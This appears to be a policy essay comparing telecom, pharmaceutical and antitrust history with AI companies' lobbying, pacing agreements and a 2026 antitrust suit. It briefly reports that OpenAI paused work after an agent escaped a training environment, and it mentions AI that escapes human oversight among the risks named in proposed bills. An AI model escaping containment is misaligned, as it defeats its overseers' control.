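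In December 1995, the Los Angeles Times' *Reform Bill Prompts a Frenzy of Lobbying* reported that companies were paying people up to $1,000 a day to hold their places in line at hearings. One congressman said the two sides had hired "anybody in this town who has a pulse". The two sides also gave similar amounts to congressional campaigns. In the six months before the Act passed, the Bells gave $2.3 million and the three largest long-distance carriers gave $2.1 million, according to *Impact of the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, from the Essential Guide to Telecommunications.

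Smaller companies had to be pressed to contribute. The president of a California association of long-distance companies asked his members for $100,000 in political donations, including at least $1,000 from each for President Clinton's campaign. He warned them that nobody could guarantee a veto. Members had an incentive to free-ride, since a veto would also have protected those who gave nothing.

The long-distance side also faked some of its public support. The Competitive Long Distance Coalition took credit for thousands of telegrams to Congress. Legislators who contacted the supposed senders found that many had never authorised a telegram, some had never heard of the bill, and one had been dead for months.

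The final Act let a Bell sell long distance in its own region only after it met a 14-point checklist for opening its local network. The first approval, for Bell Atlantic in New York, did not come until December 1999. The Bells meanwhile asked Congress to exempt data services from the restriction. Representative Billy Tauzin got a bill to do this through the House in 2002, but the Senate never passed it.

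Mergers ended the dispute. SBC, one of the Bells, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, bought MCI a few weeks later. The largest local carriers now owned the largest long-distance carriers, so the two sides had nothing left to fight about. The split between AI companies over chip exports could end similarly if, for example, more AI developers started selling their own chips.

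Economists still disagree about the Act. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, argues that it worked best where it removed legal barriers to competition, and worst where it tried to manage competition and preserve old industry structures. That is a good reason to be wary of laws that rival companies help write. But only removing the barriers would not have been neutral either, because the Bells already owned the local wires.

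### The campaign against net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful websites and apps, or charge them for faster delivery. In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules to enforce it.

Four trade associations led the industry's opposition in court: NCTA for cable companies, USTelecom for telephone companies, CTIA for wireless carriers, and ACA Connects for smaller cable operators. Telephone and cable companies often compete for the same households, but the rules applied equally to both, so defeating the rules would not give either an advantage over the other. This fits Bombardini and Trebbi's finding that firms selling similar products tend to lobby together for rules that cover the whole industry.

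The associations argued that the rules discouraged companies from investing in their networks. Supporters replied that without them, a provider could favour its own video service over a competitor's. The associations sued and lost in 2016. The following year, under President Trump, the FCC repealed the rules.

### The fake comments

Before the repeal, the FCC asked for public comments and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments and sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The group's members included AT&T, Comcast and the main wireless, cable and telecom associations.

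Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. They paid lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. These firms were supposed to recruit real supporters through advertisements, gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traced one chain of contractors from Broadband for America through a political consultancy and a second company to LCX, a small advertising firm. LCX claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to submit comments, but none had. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign.

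James settled with six firms in 2021 and 2023. The table uses figures from Insurance Journal (2023). Some counts may overlap because Ifficient passed on responses from other firms.

| Firm | Fake comments or responses | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | Over $4.4 million for Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence together |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | Included above |
| Opt-Intelligence | Over 250,000 | Included above |
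| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | Over 840,000 | $85,000 |

The broadband companies paid no penalty. James found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Each extra contractor had made it easier for the companies not to know what they were buying. But James also found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement.

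There were also fake comments in favour of net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. The industry's fake comments probably did not change the result, since Pai had already voted against the rules in 2015. But the campaign still shows what an industry group can do in its members' names. An AI company that funds a coalition should probably know which contractors the coalition hires, and so should anyone judging the company by its public statements.

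### Why the states could keep their rules

The repeal left a problem for the industry because states could pass the same rules themselves. The FCC tried to prevent this by declaring that its 2017 order overrode any similar state rules. The courts rejected that declaration because of how the FCC had carried out the repeal.

Federal law gives the FCC broad power over a "telecommunications service", such as telephone calls, but little over an "information service". In 2015 the FCC put broadband in the telecommunications category so that it could adopt the net neutrality rules. In 2017 it moved broadband to the information category and dropped the rules.

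In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington allowed most of the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the court reasoned that an agency can't override state law in an area it has no power to regulate, unless Congress expressly allows it. By moving broadband to the information category, the FCC had given up the power it needed to stop the states.

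California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. It copied the main federal rules and added limits on zero-rating, in which a provider exempts some apps from a customer's data cap. The four associations sued to block the law, as did the US Justice Department, which later dropped its case.

The associations argued that California's law conflicted with both the FCC's decision to regulate lightly and the Communications Act, and that only the federal government could regulate interstate communications. In January 2022, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected all of these arguments. Judge Mary Schroeder wrote that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority", according to Communications Daily's *9th Circuit* (2022).

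The associations also failed in New York. They jointly challenged a 2021 law that required providers to offer low-income households broadband for $15 a month, and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, according to MediaPost's *SCOTUS Won't Hear Challenge To New York $15 Broadband Law*.

The industry then won at the federal level in January 2025, when a third appeals court struck down the net neutrality rules that the FCC had restored in April 2024. The court ruled that broadband was only an information service. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains that this left the FCC without a general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acted. But state laws stayed in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. The FCC's lack of authority over broadband, which freed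 the industry from national rules, had also protected California's law.

The companies' campaign still partly succeeded. By early 2022, only seven states had adopted some form of net neutrality requirement, so providers had escaped such rules in most of the country. But the strictest state's law could change what providers did elsewhere. *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026) reports that when California's law took effect, AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from data limits, and that AT&T did so nationwide.

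### Using grants instead

In November 2025, the Trump administration further restricted state broadband laws by adding a condition to the $42 billion program that pays for broadband in places without it. A state that takes the money must promise not to enforce net neutrality rules or regulate prices for any provider that receives a share. NTIA, which runs the program, describes the condition in *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) as protecting the finances of the new networks.

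California's award is $1.42 billion, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Van Schewick calculates that five large companies, Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX, would get about 69 percent of the state's funding. For 14 years, California could not enforce the affected laws against them anywhere in the state, even far from the new connections the grants pay for.

California accepted the money in November 2026 but disputed the condition, Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The federal agency replied that the state's letter did not change the agreement, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). The associations are also still seeking help from the FCC. In September 2026, a cable industry group argued that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to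 Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. The industry had previously argued for years that the FCC lacked the authority to regulate broadband.

### What this means for AI preemption

The telecom cases suggest that the federal government will struggle to override state AI laws without AI rules of its own or action by Congress. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state requirements. The FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it power over AI models. If it couldn't regulate broadband companies closely enough to override state law, it would probably have a harder time with AI developers, which no communications law mentions.

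The order's grant conditions, which draw on the same broadband program, don't depend on the FCC's authority, but they raise other questions, such as whether Congress allowed the agency to attach them. They also work only on states that need the money.

The rulings offer much less protection against Congress, which has far more freedom than an agency to override state law. The proposed ten-year moratorium would have been a statute, so AI companies that want preemption have good reason to keep lobbying Congress. At a December 2026 panel, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

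California passed its net neutrality law because the FCC had repealed the federal rules, and states have passed AI safety laws while Congress has passed none. Companies that want one national rule might get further by supporting a federal law strict enough that states see less need for their own. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026. A company that keeps asking only for preemption of state laws looks more like the broadband associations, which didn't want anyone to regulate them.

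### Faster drug reviews in exchange for fees

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it added a requirement to show that they worked. The industry therefore negotiates with a regulator that can block its products. Its main trade association, PhRMA, has been involved in three large bargains with the government since the early 1990s, the first under a different name.

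In the 1980s, drug companies opposed paying the FDA to review their applications. They worried that Congress would cut the agency's budget by the same amount, leaving reviews as slow as before. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required Congress to maintain its own funding for the agency. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. By 1997, it was supposed to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months and 90 percent of priority reviews within six.

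This was a good deal for the companies. The fee for a full application started at $100,000. A drug with sales of $360 million a year brings in about $1 million a day, so getting approval even one day sooner would have covered the fee several times over. Congress gave small companies a discount, and later waived the fee for their first application.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

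The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs, which could lead the agency to go easy on the industry. But a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient regulator. This makes the FDA less vulnerable than the credit-rating agencies were before 2008, since their customers could go elsewhere.

Companies have more influence over the deadlines. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates new goals with the industry before Congress renews it. The current version runs until September 2027. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed their data. The auditors had reported in 2002 that the share of new drugs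 companies withdrew for safety reasons changed little overall, from about 3.1 percent before the fees began to 3.5 percent afterwards.

### The ban on Medicare price negotiation

In 2003, Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Drug companies had feared that a government buying so many drugs would demand lower prices. They supported this version because private insurers would run it and the law barred the government from interfering in price negotiations between insurers and drug makers.

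The companies' main concession was to stop resisting a large new federal program. They received millions of customers with subsidised coverage. They also got higher prices on drugs for about six million poor patients who moved to the new benefit from Medicaid, which requires manufacturers to pay large rebates.

The House passed the final bill by 220 votes to 215, after its leaders held the vote open for almost three hours to change enough minds. Tauzin, the congressman who had championed the Bells, helped write it. Just over a year later he became president of PhRMA. Critics understandably thought he had written the law to get the job, but the timing doesn't prove it.

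The ban may have mattered less at first than its opponents believed. The Congressional Budget Office repeatedly advised that lifting it would save very little unless the government could also refuse to cover a drug or set its price. Private insurers were already negotiating discounts, and a government that had to cover nearly every drug would have had little leverage to get lower prices.

### The 2009 deal and how it came apart

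PhRMA made its next deal in June 2009, with the Obama White House and Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee. The drug companies agreed to contribute about $80 billion over ten years toward health reform. They would pay larger Medicaid rebates, a new annual fee, and half the cost of brand-name drugs for Medicare patients who had reached a gap in their coverage. The industry also paid for advertisements supporting reform.

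In return, the White House agreed not to back government negotiation of drug prices or imports of cheaper drugs, both of which Obama had promised as a candidate. The drug companies also stood to gain millions of newly insured customers. Health reform became law in March 2010 without price negotiation or drug imports.

Tauzin thought he had settled the industry's share of the cost, but the deal could not bind later Congresses. In 2018, Congress raised the discount that drug companies gave patients in Medicare's coverage gap from 50 to 70 percent, over the companies' objections. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 then ended part of the 2003 bargain.

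| | What companies gave | What they received | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fees for FDA reviews | Review deadlines | Renewed every five years |
| 2003 | Support for a Medicare drug benefit | New customers and a ban on government negotiation | Partly ended in 2022 |
| 2009 | About $80 billion over ten years | New customers and White House opposition to price negotiation | Congress asked for more in 2018 and 2022 |

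The 2022 law requires Medicare to negotiate prices for some of its most expensive drugs once they have been on the market for several years without a generic competitor. Medicare also has a threat that was missing in 2003, because a company that refuses to negotiate must pay a very heavy tax on its sales of the drug or withdraw all its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid. PhRMA fought the bill, and several companies sued, but the first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. They were 38 to 79 percent below list prices, although Medicare saved less than that because insurers had already won discounts.

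The companies kept all of the protection they won in 2003 for almost two decades. They have part of it today because the old ban still applies to drugs that Medicare has not selected.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines jointly pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation for a vaccine only after a large final-stage trial had shown it was safe and effective. The trial had to be designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

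Trump had been suggesting that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many people feared that he would push the FDA to approve one too early. The law allowed this, because in an emergency the FDA can authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", a much weaker test than the one for full approval. The companies had promised not to take advantage of that weaker test.

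A company that made this promise alone would have risked a competitor applying first and taking the early orders. The joint pledge reduced that risk, so it is a good example of companies cooperating because none wanted to hold back alone. The pledge also helped every signer, since people who distrusted one rushed vaccine might have refused all of them.

The companies kept the pledge in the United States. Pfizer's chief executive announced in October that the company would not apply for authorisation before the third week of November, because it needed more safety data. It applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks later. Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax also had results from large trials before they applied. Merck abandoned its vaccines after disappointing early results, and AstraZeneca never received US authorisation.

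The companies could use the FDA's standard. The FDA had said in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective. In October, it added that at least half the people in a trial should have been followed for two months after their last dose. The agency could check compliance by examining the trial data, and anyone could see when a company applied.

Breaking the pledge would also have gained a company very little, because the FDA could have refused an application that lacked good evidence, and the company would have been embarrassed. The regulator had removed most of the reward for racing that creates a prisoner's dilemma. The pledge mattered mainly in case political pressure made the FDA give way. That didn't happen, so it is unknown how the companies would have behaved if it had.

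Developers that had not signed the pledge could not undercut it in the American market. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before completing a large trial, but nobody could sell it in the United States without the FDA's permission.

### How close AI is to having an FDA

AI companies that promise to pace their work have almost none of this support. They have not agreed on a measure of dangerous capability, as the dispute over perplexity showed. Outside evaluators depend on each company for access and for permission to publish, as METR did at Anthropic. A developer outside a pacing agreement can also release its model's weights for people anywhere to download. The vaccine pledge is therefore good evidence that fierce competitors can keep a joint safety promise, but it gives little reason to think they can do so without a regulator.

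The drug industry shows that companies can operate under a regulator that can block their products. FDA approval gives doctors and patients evidence that a drug works, which they could not easily check themselves. AI companies might benefit similarly if customers came to trust an official safety test. Strict rules also don't have to shut out newcomers. Moderna and Novavax brought their first products to market during the pandemic, although both received a great deal of government money to develop their vaccines.

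The history of drug fees is directly relevant to proposals for an AI regulator partly funded by companies. The FDA could refuse unsafe drugs for more than fifty years before companies began paying for its reviews. Hassabis's proposed standards body would depend on industry money from the start and get the power to block releases only later. It would have to become strict after its funders had grown used to lenient oversight.

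If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug company still has to wait for approval. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. That would give AI companies a reason to want an understaffed regulator, whereas drug companies agreed to pay for more reviewers because a slow FDA was costing them money.

AI companies that hope to accept federal oversight in exchange for freedom from state law may also be disappointed. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label did not prevent a patient from suing the manufacturer under state law for inadequate warnings. The patient, Diana Levine, had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug that the FDA had approved decades earlier.

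## What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

American antitrust law lets competing companies ask the government for almost anything, including a law that would ruin another competitor. It doesn't let them agree privately to compete less, and good intentions are rarely a defence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, but if they agreed on the same limit among themselves, their customers could sue.

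### Asking the government together

The rule on joint lobbying comes from a 1961 Supreme Court case between railroads and trucking companies. The railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against trucks, some of it under the names of supposedly independent groups, and had persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier loads. The truckers argued that the railroads were trying to destroy them as competitors. The Court ruled for the railroads anyway, because the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, does not restrict attempts to influence legislation. A 1965 ruling protected lobbying of executive officials too, and a 1972 ruling extended the protection to agencies and courts. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after a party in each of the first two cases.

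The doctrine protects joint lobbying whether the companies want weaker rules, want to burden a competitor or fear their own products. A joint letter to the government, such as the July 2026 letter on open-weight models, therefore carries about as little antitrust risk as joint action can. Because motive doesn't affect the protection, we can't infer why the companies lobby from the absence of antitrust suits over it.

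Companies lose this protection if their petition is a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit meant only to burden a competitor with legal costs. They also lose it if they pressure the government by restricting competition. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city gave in. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, although the lawyers could legally have asked for the same raise. AI companies would face the same legal problem if they all stopped training models until Congress passed a safety law.

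### How courts judge private agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons.

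Both tests require an agreement. A company that slows down alone doesn't break Section 1, so OpenAI's decision to pause its own training in August 2026 raised no problem under it. Competitors also take on little antitrust risk by learning from each other how to make a product safer, but they take on much more by agreeing on what to sell or when to sell it.

Most sharing of safety findings would probably be legal under the rule of reason. If one company finds a way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards and warns the others, customers get safer products and the companies still compete. The danger is that a conversation about safety moves on to release dates, prices or spending on computing. Publishing a finding, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their perplexity scores, is generally safer than passing it privately to a few competitors, since customers and smaller companies can use it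 too.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give companies some extra protection. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that the Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

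Common testing standards also normally fall under the rule of reason. They can help customers compare models and spare each company from inventing its own tests. But companies may use a standard to exclude a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code, so the steel companies argued that their campaign amounted to lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1988, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

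That ruling would matter for a private AI standards body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed. If closed-model companies packed its committees to make open-weight models fail its test, the government's later adoption of the test would not by itself give those companies Noerr-Pennington immunity. Supervision by a federal agency might change that, depending on how much power Congress gave it.

### An agreed limit on development

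An agreement to limit development speed is much riskier. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), after Anthropic raised the possibility in June of a coordinated pause. He points out that such a pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts ordinarily treat agreed limits on output as illegal per se.

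The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and found a way to reduce it. The risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal promise to pause could be illegal per se. Felstead thinks a version in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

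Companies need precise terms, inspections and penalties before they can trust each other to slow down AI development, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement and show exactly what it restricted. Vague promises are legally safer but easier to break.

The companies might persuade a court to use the rule of reason instead. The Supreme Court used it in 1984 to review limits on televised college football, because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on a pace, so this precedent doesn't help them much.

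Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and that judges were not supposed to make exceptions for industries where it seemed dangerous.

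Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that followed a failed safety test, but a company that relied on this would be taking a considerable legal risk.

### What the car makers agreed

The car industry shows how companies can work together on safety or pollution in order to do less about it. In January 1969, the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced pollution from cars. The companies had agreed to share their patents on this equipment without royalties, and had allegedly agreed not to install it until a date that suited all of them. The patent sharing resembled the tobacco companies' agreement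 to share safety discoveries, which gave each company less reason to look for any. The car makers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement barred them from restraining each other's development of pollution controls.

The European case is closer to what could go wrong with AI safety standards. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about AdBlue, a fluid that helps remove harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014, the three companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

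The Commission objected to only some of what the companies had discussed. It told them they could agree on the shape of the filler neck and on quality standards for the fluid, and could develop some software together. By the same reasoning, AI companies could probably agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, but they probably could not agree to limit their safeguards to what the test required.

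Companies can also face an antitrust investigation for agreeing to stricter standards. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to limit car emissions more strictly than the Trump administration was planning to. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry that summer and closed it in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.

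The four companies' best defence was that each had dealt with California's regulator, so their deal was not purely private. AI companies might likewise be legally safer if each made its pacing commitment to a government. But official approval doesn't automatically protect a private agreement. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for fixing prices, although the companies said federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it.

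These cases are an imperfect guide to pacing agreements between AI companies, which differ from both kinds of agreement the car makers reached. The car makers in the 1969 and 2021 cases held back a feature that made their products cleaner. A pacing agreement would hold back the capabilities that make AI models dangerous, which are also much of what customers pay for. The 2019 deal limited how much cars could pollute, but not how many the companies could make. An AI agreement modelled on it would require stronger safeguards without limiting how fast companies could develop their models.

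### The September lawsuit

A class action filed on 18 September 2026 could test how much agreement the law requires. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit in a federal court in northern California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and hope to represent all such paying subscribers in the country.

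They allege that the companies reached most of their agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied to Amodei's essay. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The harm they claim is that paid subscriptions will be worth less if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition.

The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing on restraint together, which they call a "shortcut," Huamani reported. They don't object to a company slowing itself down for safety, or to the companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their position follows the line between lobbying and private agreement quite closely. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private deals.

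The hardest part will be proving an agreement. In 2007, the Supreme Court threw out a case in which customers accused the Baby Bells, the regional telephone companies, of agreeing to stay out of each other's territory. The customers had quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in another Bell's territory might make a quick dollar but that "doesn't make it right". The Court ruled that similar behaviour was not enough, and that a complaint must include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. The AI companies can argue that their chief executives simply reacted to the same frightening evidence.

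A 1939 case about film distribution is more helpful to the plaintiffs. A cinema chain sent the same letter to eight distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had talked to each other. Each knew that the others had received the same invitation, and they went along with it. Amodei's essay was at least as visible as the letter, and the three replies arrived within nine hours.

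But the film distributors also changed their contracts, whereas the AI companies had not agreed on any limit to their progress. Saying "Dario is right" commits a company to little. The only specific step that both Amodei and Altman promised was to host outside evaluators, which doesn't by itself restrict what either company sells. OpenAI paused some of its work again soon after the lawsuit, but it attributed this to an agent escaping from a training environment. The plaintiffs would need evidence that it paused because of the other companies.

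The companies can also point out that Amodei's essay was partly a request to the government. He wrote that officials should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and suggested a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Noerr-Pennington should protect that request. It would not protect the companies if they privately agreed to slow down while waiting for an answer.

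Subscribers would also find it very hard to prove damages, because they would have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement. If the companies hadn't slowed down, there might be no loss.

A government case could be easier in one respect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for inviting a competitor to collude, even if the competitor never accepts. In 2010, it accused the truck rental company U-Haul of doing this, partly through its chief executive's remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the law the FTC uses in these cases, and there is no sign that the FTC has accused Amodei of this.

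The four companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. It appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling by early December.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines that explained how they assessed collaborations between competitors and described some that they were unlikely to challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the withdrawal, according to the law firm Cadwalader. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy and did not reflect how the law had developed.

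Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. In February 2026, the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and Ferguson said their predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the FTC. The agencies extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

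The old guidelines never mentioned AI, so losing them probably matters less than the companies' supporters suggest. They also didn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the four subscribers could have filed the same lawsuit if the guidelines had still been in force.

New guidance could still help with the easier cases. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes what happened in cybersecurity, where companies had been reluctant to warn competitors about attacks. In April 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing such warnings. Congress wrote the protection into federal law 20 months later. According to the article, uncertainty is worse for small AI companies, which have less money for lawyers and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

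A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before carrying it out, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a vulnerability in several companies' models, but less of an obstacle for a pacing agreement that the companies expect to last for years.

### Two proposals for an exemption

Members of Congress have drafted two similar antitrust exemptions for AI companies. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, wrote the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to a larger bill. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the second, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Latta and the Democrat George Whitesides sponsored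 in the House.

Both proposals cover similar dangers, including AI that helps someone build biological or nuclear weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human oversight or improves itself in a way that risks one of those outcomes. The dangers also include theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The proposals differ more in how they treat an agreed delay.

| | Latta amendment | Schiff–Banks bill |
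|---|---|---|
| Sharing information and help | Exempt | Exempt |
| Delaying or limiting a model | Exempts exchanges of information or help for "coordinating strategies" to do so | Exempts coordination and agreements to do so |
| Who gets written notice before a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |
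| When the government can override the exemption | If either agency determines that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive | If the companies can't prove their purpose, or the government shows that their conduct will probably increase AI risks overall |

The difference in the row on delays could decide a case. The Senate bill would clearly let companies agree to delay a model. Latta's wording protects the discussions needed to plan a delay, but a court could find that it doesn't protect the delay itself. A court might instead read the exemption more generously, because it would be odd for Congress to ask for notice of a "coordinated delay" that remained illegal.

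Latta's version also makes the exemption easier to lose. Under the Senate bill, the government would have to make its case in court. Latta's amendment would remove the protection if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably. This might catch a real cartel sooner, but it would also let an administration that disliked a slowdown threaten the companies taking part. The car emissions inquiry gives companies some reason to worry about such threats.

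Both proposals require companies to have internal controls on how they use shared information. An agreement is exempt only if no more than an "insubstantial part" of it (or, in Latta's version, of the use of the information) serves a purpose other than reducing the danger. That would be hard to show for a pause that also saved each company billions of dollars. Both also state that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or swapping information about costs. Neither repeats this for delays, though the companies would still have to prove their purpose.

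Just Security, whose contributors advised the bill's sponsors, gives two examples of why companies might need to delay a model together. They might all want to let the government examine new models for longer than 30 days. They might also want to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese developers have less time to copy them. Neither plan works well if one competitor launches normally.

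The safeguards against a self-serving delay are weaker than they look, though. The companies have to notify the government, but they don't have to get its approval or wait for a reply. Neither proposal limits how long a delay may last, and both keep the notices secret, so subscribers might never learn what the companies had agreed to. A better bill would set an end date and require publication of at least the length of the delay and the reason for it.

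The Senate bill had not advanced past introduction by late July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Senators had also at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). None of these exemptions appears to have become law by early December.

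An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe either. The 2021 fines show that the European Commission will punish an agreement to hold back technology. Its antitrust chief argued in September that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Whether antitrust is an excuse

Some critics think the companies use antitrust law as an excuse to avoid things they don't want to do anyway. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC Chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the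 Trump administration had dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

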